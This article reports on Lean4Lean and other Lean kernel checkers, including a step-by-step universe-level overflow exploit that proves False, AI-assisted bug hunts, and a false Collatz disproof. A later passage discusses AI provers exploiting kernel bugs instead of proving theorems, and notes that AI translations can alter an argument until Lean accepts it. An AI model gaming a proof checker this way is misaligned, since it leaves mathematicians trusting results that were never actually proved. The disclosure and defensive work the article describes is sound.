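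Carneiro still believes the theorems are true. A version of the Church–Rosser theorem, another major part of the proof, seems to be intact. The theorem says that different ways of computing a term can always be continued to a common result. Carneiro's version has to allow for differences between proofs, and it uses a form of computation that need not terminate. He still needs a better measure for the induction. One alternative is to make every term carry its types explicitly, as Vincent Siles and Hugo Herbelin did for a related family of theories. Unique typing then follows almost immediately, but someone has to show that the kernel's ordinary terms can be annotated correctly, which is much the same problem. Carneiro has asked type theorists for help.

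The mistake does not affect the thesis's argument that Lean's type theory is consistent, because the thesis also describes ways to build the set-theoretic model without unique typing.

### The overflow bug

When Carneiro gave a talk on Lean4Lean in June 2025, he had been making progress on verifying the program for only about three weeks and had already found a soundness bug.

The bug started with a shortcut in `inferLambda`, which works out the type of a function's body and then simplifies the result in a few easy cases. One is a function that ignores its argument, so applying it just returns the body. To recognize this case, the kernel checks whether the body contains any unbound variables. Searching the whole body would be slow, so Lean stores the answer with every expression, in a 64-bit number that also holds other facts. Twenty of the bits record how far out the expression's unbound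 variables reach.

Carneiro had to prove that these 20 bits are always right, but they can't be, because expressions can be nested to any depth and 20 bits can only count to about a million. Lean checked for overflow, but it used `panic!`, which prints an error message and continues with a default value. Here the default is 0, meaning there are no variables. Carneiro calls this "the worst possible answer", because it switches on every shortcut that depends on variables being absent.

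To find out whether anyone could exploit this, he worked backwards from the failed proof to an input that a user could give the kernel. He used universe levels, which have a packed number of their own:

1. Let f(ℓ) = max(0, ℓ). Levels are never negative, so f changes nothing.
2. Apply f to a universe variable u, 2^24 times (about 16.8 million). The resulting expression still equals u.
3. The packed number has 24 bits for the depth of a level expression, so a depth of 2^24 is just too large. Lean panics, continues with 0, and from then on treats the expression as containing no variable.
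4. If an expression contains no variable, it can't matter whether that variable was u or v. One can therefore derive that f applied 2^24 times to u equals f applied 2^24 times to v.
5. The two sides are equal to u and v, so any two universe levels are equal. In particular, level 0 equals level 1, which makes `Prop`, the universe of propositions, equal to `Type`, the universe of ordinary types.

This easily leads to a contradiction. The type of natural numbers belongs to `Type`, so it would now count as a proposition, with 0 and 1 as proofs. All proofs of a proposition are equal, so 0 would equal 1. Carneiro gave Lean's developers a concrete proof of False.

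In his fix on GitHub, de Moura calls this "an adversarial soundness attack" (leodemoura, 2025). An attacker could also redirect the error messages, so a user might not notice the panic. The developers merged the fix on 31 May 2025, along with a similar one for ordinary expressions, for which no one had yet found an exploit.

Carneiro had noticed the limit on universe levels two years earlier, in May 2023, when he traced an error to it and concluded that "this is not a soundness bug" (Huỳnh and Carneiro). He may well have been right at the time. Another participant in the discussion assumed that Lean would raise an error as soon as it computed the number, and de Moura writes that the attack works because a failed check "no longer aborts execution".

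This bug is good evidence that formal verification is valuable. Testing on real proofs would never have triggered it, because no universe level in Mathlib has anywhere near 16 million nested operations. Comparing the two kernels would probably have missed it too, because both use Lean's own expression type. Carneiro found it because he could not prove a theorem that looked obvious.

The repository's `bugs-found.md` file lists kernel bugs that the project has uncovered. Because Lean4Lean follows the C++ code so closely, most of the bugs and peculiarities Carneiro found while formalizing it are in both programs. For the same reason, he hopes that verifying Lean4Lean will provide strong evidence that the C++ code is correct. This evidence would be indirect, because nobody has proved that the two programs always agree.

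### What the fix left unresolved

The fix moved the panic into C++, where it stops the program, so a running kernel can no longer continue with the wrong value. The fix also hid from Lean's logic how the packed number is computed.

The verification still has a problem. The function that reads the 20 bits is visible to Lean's logic, so Lean can prove that its result is always less than 2^20, although the correct answer has no such limit. Carneiro's proof needs the two to agree, so he assumes this in an axiom named `looseBVarRange_eq`, which he calls unsound. Any expression that would contradict the axiom crashes the program before the kernel can use it, but Lean's logic does not model the crash.

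In principle, then, one could use this axiom to prove anything, including that a faulty checker is correct. There is no sign that Carneiro's proof goes wrong this way, but readers have to judge for themselves whether it uses the axiom harmlessly, and formal proofs are meant to make such judgments unnecessary. A reviewer of leodemoura had suggested two remedies: lower the permitted range slightly, so that a correct implementation could exist, or also hide the functions that read the packed numbers. The published paper still depends on the axiom.

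### What Gödel's theorem allows

Even a complete verification would not prove outright that Lean is consistent. Carneiro's proofs are written in Lean, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they cannot show, without further assumptions, that False cannot be derived from Lean's rules. He can still prove that the checker follows those rules, because that result does not imply that the rules are consistent.

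Carneiro plans to formalize the relative result from the thesis, that Lean's rules do not prove False if enough inaccessible cardinals exist. In Huỳnh and Carneiro, he notes that Lean can also prove that a weaker version of itself, with only *n* universes, has a model. This is less restrictive than it sounds, since the largest universe in Mathlib was number 4 when he once worked it out.

These results won't persuade anyone who seriously doubts Lean, since an inconsistent Lean could prove them too. Proving them is more useful for finding mistakes, such as the overflow bug and the error in the thesis.

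### Comparison with MetaRocq

The closest comparison is MetaRocq, a verified checker for Rocq written in Rocq. Carneiro describes Lean4Lean as "MetaRocq, but for Lean". He first wrote a checker that handles all of Mathlib and then started on the proofs. The MetaRocq team, which had about six people in 2025, worked in the opposite order and proved much more about a checker that covers less of the language.

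MetaRocq includes a proof that its checker is complete, meaning that it accepts every valid term of the theory it covers. Carneiro can't prove this for Lean, because Lean's typing is undecidable. But according to Carneiro, MetaRocq could not yet check Rocq's standard library, because it lacked template polymorphism (one of Rocq's ways of using the same definition in different universes) and the eta rule for functions. MetaRocq also takes Rocq's guard checker for recursive functions as an axiom, and its soundness proof assumes that computation terminates, which is false for Lean.

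Two differences between Lean and Rocq limit what Carneiro can borrow from MetaRocq. In MetaRocq, equality between terms does not depend on their types, which makes the proofs much simpler. Lean's rule that all proofs of a proposition are equal makes this impossible, because the checker must use the types of two terms to confirm that they are proofs before it can apply the rule. Unique typing takes a different form in Rocq because a type in one universe also belongs to all larger ones, so MetaRocq proves instead that each term has a "principal" type.

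### The state of the proof in late 2026

In October 2026 de Moura expected the verification of Lean4Lean to be complete within months. In December Breitner reported a rumour that AI had finished the metatheory, which would presumably include unique typing. The proof was unpublished, and until it appears, the published paper is the best guide to what has been proved.

A finished proof would also make it easier to improve the kernel. Carneiro describes the current kernel as algorithmically inefficient, but says that radical changes to how it computes are too risky to consider without verification. With a proof, a developer could try a faster method and use Lean to check whether the kernel still follows the rules.

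## How much trust a second kernel adds

A second checker is useful if it rejects a bad proof that the first one accepts. Lean4Lean is less likely to do this than most checkers, because it is a port of the C++ kernel. Redesigning it would make it more independent, but a correctness proof for the new design would be weaker evidence about the C++ code.

Descriptions of Lean4Lean differ on how independent it is. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June list it among the independent kernels, and Carneiro calls it an "independent reimplementation" in the published paper. But the project description on Reservoir warns that Lean4Lean "likely shares some implementation bugs" with the C++ kernel. A bug showed which description was right less than two months after the slides were published.

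### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", produced with AI help. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

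The bug was in how the kernel checked nested inductive types, which it does by making a temporary copy of the outer type. The copy left out any parameters that the type's constructors didn't use, and the kernel checked only the copy, so it never checked the arguments the user had supplied for those parameters. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks these arguments first. Only a program that sent its own declaration directly to the kernel could trigger it.

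Some people suggested restricting such programs. De Moura rejected the idea because an attacker can also write .olean files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad declarations without help from the elaborator.

Lean4Lean had the same bug, because Carneiro had ported this part of the C++ code. Nanoda did check the neglected arguments, but it had an unrelated bug in its treatment of projections. The disproof put a term that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the one place the official kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the kernel bug had only recently become available.

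An up-to-date nanoda, run alongside the official kernel, would have rejected the disproof. Running Lean4Lean instead would not have helped, so the project description was right, at least about this bug.

De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to complete the verification of inductive types. This is convincing, because verifying `addDecl` requires Carneiro to prove that every declaration it accepts is well-typed, and he could not have done so while the program left an argument unchecked. He found the overflow bug in much the same way. But inductive types are among the last parts of the verification, and Kumar's AI-assisted disproof exposed the bug first.

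### AI searches for kernel bugs

The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. On 22 July the developers had fixed another soundness bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean (2026) release notes rate this bug as less serious, because an attacker would need to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

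After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam, who wrote the Lean 3 checker tc and now works at OpenAI, used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to search the kernel and found several more programming mistakes. De Moura links to six fixes and reports that nanoda caught all of the bugs. He doesn't mention whether Lean4Lean caught them, so his report is good evidence for using nanoda but not Lean4Lean.

Some of the soundness bugs fixed in that release were also more dangerous than Hulin's. As the Lean Language Reference explains, a proof that exploited one of them still passed when a user exported it to a file and checked it in a separate process. Such a proof could therefore get past comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources, unless the user also ran an external checker such as nanoda. Comparator's public website now runs nanoda by default.

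These searches raised the question of whether an AI told to prove a theorem might exploit a kernel bug instead. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) considers this theoretical so far. He has seen no AI agent try it without an explicit request, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. A LessWrong post from September, *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, describes a wager on whether it will happen. Max, who is betting that it will, argues that companies have strong incentives to train models on formal proofs, and that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat.

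This possibility makes the choice of a second checker more important. An honest author is very unlikely to hit bugs in two different checkers in the same proof, but an attacker can look for a pair of bugs and combine them, as in the Collatz disproof. The attacker may need only one bug if the second checker is a port.

### Paulson's objection

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that rechecking is worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he does not know of "a single instance" in which an independent checker detected a soundness error that had got past a kernel. In the Collatz case, nanoda failed too. He compares storing complete proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work when the first one breaks down. Proof assistants in the tradition of Robin Milner don't need to store proofs, because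 they use the programming language's type system to ensure that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem.

Paulson also argues that the kernels of systems like Lean and Rocq contain too much. In set theory or simple type theory, one can derive recursive functions and data types from a few axioms, as Isabelle does. This is laborious, but the work happens outside the kernel, so a mistake in it can't cause a contradiction. He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

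De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, doesn't mention Paulson but contains an answer to his first point. The disproof needed two bugs in two programs, and nanoda caught all the bugs Selsam found. Those were examples from a bug hunt, not proofs anyone believed, so Paulson could say they aren't what he had in mind. But a checker that rejects a bug hunter's example would also reject the same trick in a supposed proof of a famous conjecture. His first point is therefore no longer a strong argument against independent checkers, though it still applies to Lean4Lean, which shared the Collatz bug.

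His second point is stronger. The Collatz bug was in code for a task that Lean 3 handled outside its kernel. Breitner has since shown that much of this work can be done outside the kernel. His tool `lean-inductive-models`, announced in August, constructs any Lean inductive type from five basic ones and proves its computation rules as ordinary theorems.

This doesn't mean Lean could simply remove inductive types from the kernel. The kernel has to treat the two sides of a computation rule as definitionally equal, and an ordinary theorem that they are equal isn't enough. Arthur Adjedj is now working on a plan to simplify the kernel's logic, and on simpler kernels whose specifications would be easier to check.

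### con-leche and con-ron

Breitner thought the real solution was a verified checker, and Lean4Lean seemed the best hope for one. But its metatheory was unfinished and the bugs made the problem urgent, so he looked for a quicker alternative.

His first idea was a checker that would justify each step as it went. On 30 July he asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to modify nanoda so that it would prove every step in a small system for set theory. For example, whenever the checker found that *e* has type *t*, it would also prove that the set for *e* is an element of the set for *t*. After a few weeks this worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow. The checker had to build and keep many proofs. It also had to recheck facts that an ordinary checker can assume, such as that an argument belongs to a function's domain.

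He abandoned that approach, and his next checker, con-leche, has a single proof that covers everything it will ever accept. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) calls con-leche the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. The proof shows that every environment con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, built along the lines of Carneiro's thesis. Con-leche therefore can't accept a proof of False, assuming that the set theory is consistent.

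Con-leche and Lean4Lean reach this guarantee by different routes:

```
Lean4Lean:   accepted  ⟹  follows Lean's typing rules  ⟹  true in the set model
con-leche:   accepted  ⟹  true in the set model
```

The second step for Lean4Lean is the soundness theorem from the thesis, which Carneiro has yet to formalize. Con-leche's theorem connects con-leche directly to the model. This is enough for someone who only wants to know that a theorem isn't false, but it doesn't show that con-leche follows Lean's typing rules, and it is much weaker evidence about the C++ kernel. For that reason, de Moura still considers Lean4Lean's verification important.

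The proof hasn't made con-leche slow. On Mathlib, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and with eight threads it checks the whole library in about 100 seconds.

Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime (the support code that every compiled Lean program uses), including its library for large numbers. To reduce this dependence, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that con-ron faithfully implements con-leche's checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so running both checkers gives good protection against compiler bugs. It gives less protection against a mistake in Aeneas or in the theorem that both checkers rely on. De Moura doesn't report con-ron's speed.

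### Checking with several kernels

Lean 4.35, released in October 2026, makes it easy to run these checkers together. The command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it with the official kernel in a sandbox, away from the rest of Lean. With the `--paranoid` option it also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption, and four other checkers:

| Checker | Language | Origin | What its proof covers |
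|---|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Rust | Bailey's separate implementation | No proof |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | Port of the C++ kernel | The core functions follow the typing rules, with the gaps described earlier |
| con-leche | Lean | Claude, supervised by Breitner | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory |
| con-ron | Rust | AI translation of con-leche | It implements con-leche's algorithm |

Lean4Lean currently adds the least to this set. Nanoda is better at catching mistakes in the C++ kernel's reasoning, and con-leche has the stronger theorem. But if Lean4Lean rejects a proof that the official kernel accepts, the cause should be fairly easy to find, because the two programs are so similar. Lean4Lean will add more if Carneiro completes the verification.

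The first big test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 17 million lines. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran several checks that day with help from Claude Code. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche accepted the exported proof, a file of about 62 GB, in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. Nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads.

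Lean4Lean accepted all 175,187 compiled modules. Five of them first hit its default step limit during long calculations, and passed after Sutherland raised the limit.

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they did not support one of its inductive types. A newer version of con-leche handled the type. The next day's joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also lists con-ron among the checkers that had checked the proof. The communities expressed full confidence in the result and cited the proofs behind con-leche and con-ron as an answer to the worry that Lean's logic itself might be flawed.

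External checkers may not be able to handle even larger projects. De Moura mentions one repository of more than 50 million lines, and he considers the current way of running these checkers unsuitable for that scale. He wants a more compact export format and checkers that can recheck only what has changed.

### What a complete proof would leave to trust

Even if Carneiro finishes the verification, including inductive types and `addDecl`, Lean4Lean's users would still depend on Lean's compiler and runtime being correct. The theorem would be about the source code, but users run the program that the compiler makes from it.

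In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* used a bug in the Lean runtime to produce a false proof. The proof relied on `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. Lean lists the extra axiom this requires, so a careful reader can spot such a proof. But Lean4Lean runs on the same runtime, and if a bug made it compute the wrong answer, Lean would not list an extra axiom.

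The `Expr` type that Lean4Lean shares with the C++ kernel would also remain a weak point, as the overflow bug and the unsound axiom show. Nanoda, written in Rust, doesn't depend on that type.

The official kernel checks the proof that Lean4Lean is correct, so if it has a soundness bug, it could in principle accept a false proof. The same applies to con-leche, whose proof the official kernel also checks. Lean4Lean can check its own source code, but this doesn't help if it shares the official kernel's bug. Checking the proofs with nanoda as well would be better, because a false proof would then have to pass two quite different programs.

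Someone would also still have to check that the formal statement is the intended one. For the Riemann hypothesis this was relatively easy, because Mathlib already had a definition that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Two tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that definition.

Comparing statements is not enough if the definitions behind them come from an untrusted source. SafeVerify is an earlier tool for checking AI-written proofs against a trusted statement. In September 2025, Jason Rute reported in the Huỳnh and Carneiro forum thread that Carneiro thought the tool's code looked secure but had noticed a related problem, that it trusts imported files. Lean4Lean also trusts imported files when a user checks a single module without the `--fresh` flag. For the Riemann hypothesis, Sutherland dealt with this by confirming that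 the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones.

Often nobody has done this kind of work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. It argues that AI-generated Lean code is strong evidence only after it passes certain tests, including a check that the statement is right, and that nobody had yet run those tests systematically on these papers.

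A correct formal theorem also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with its Lean version, and finds that the two do not correspond. When an AI translates a proof into Lean, it can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The resulting Lean proof can be valid, but it provides no assurance about the paper's argument.
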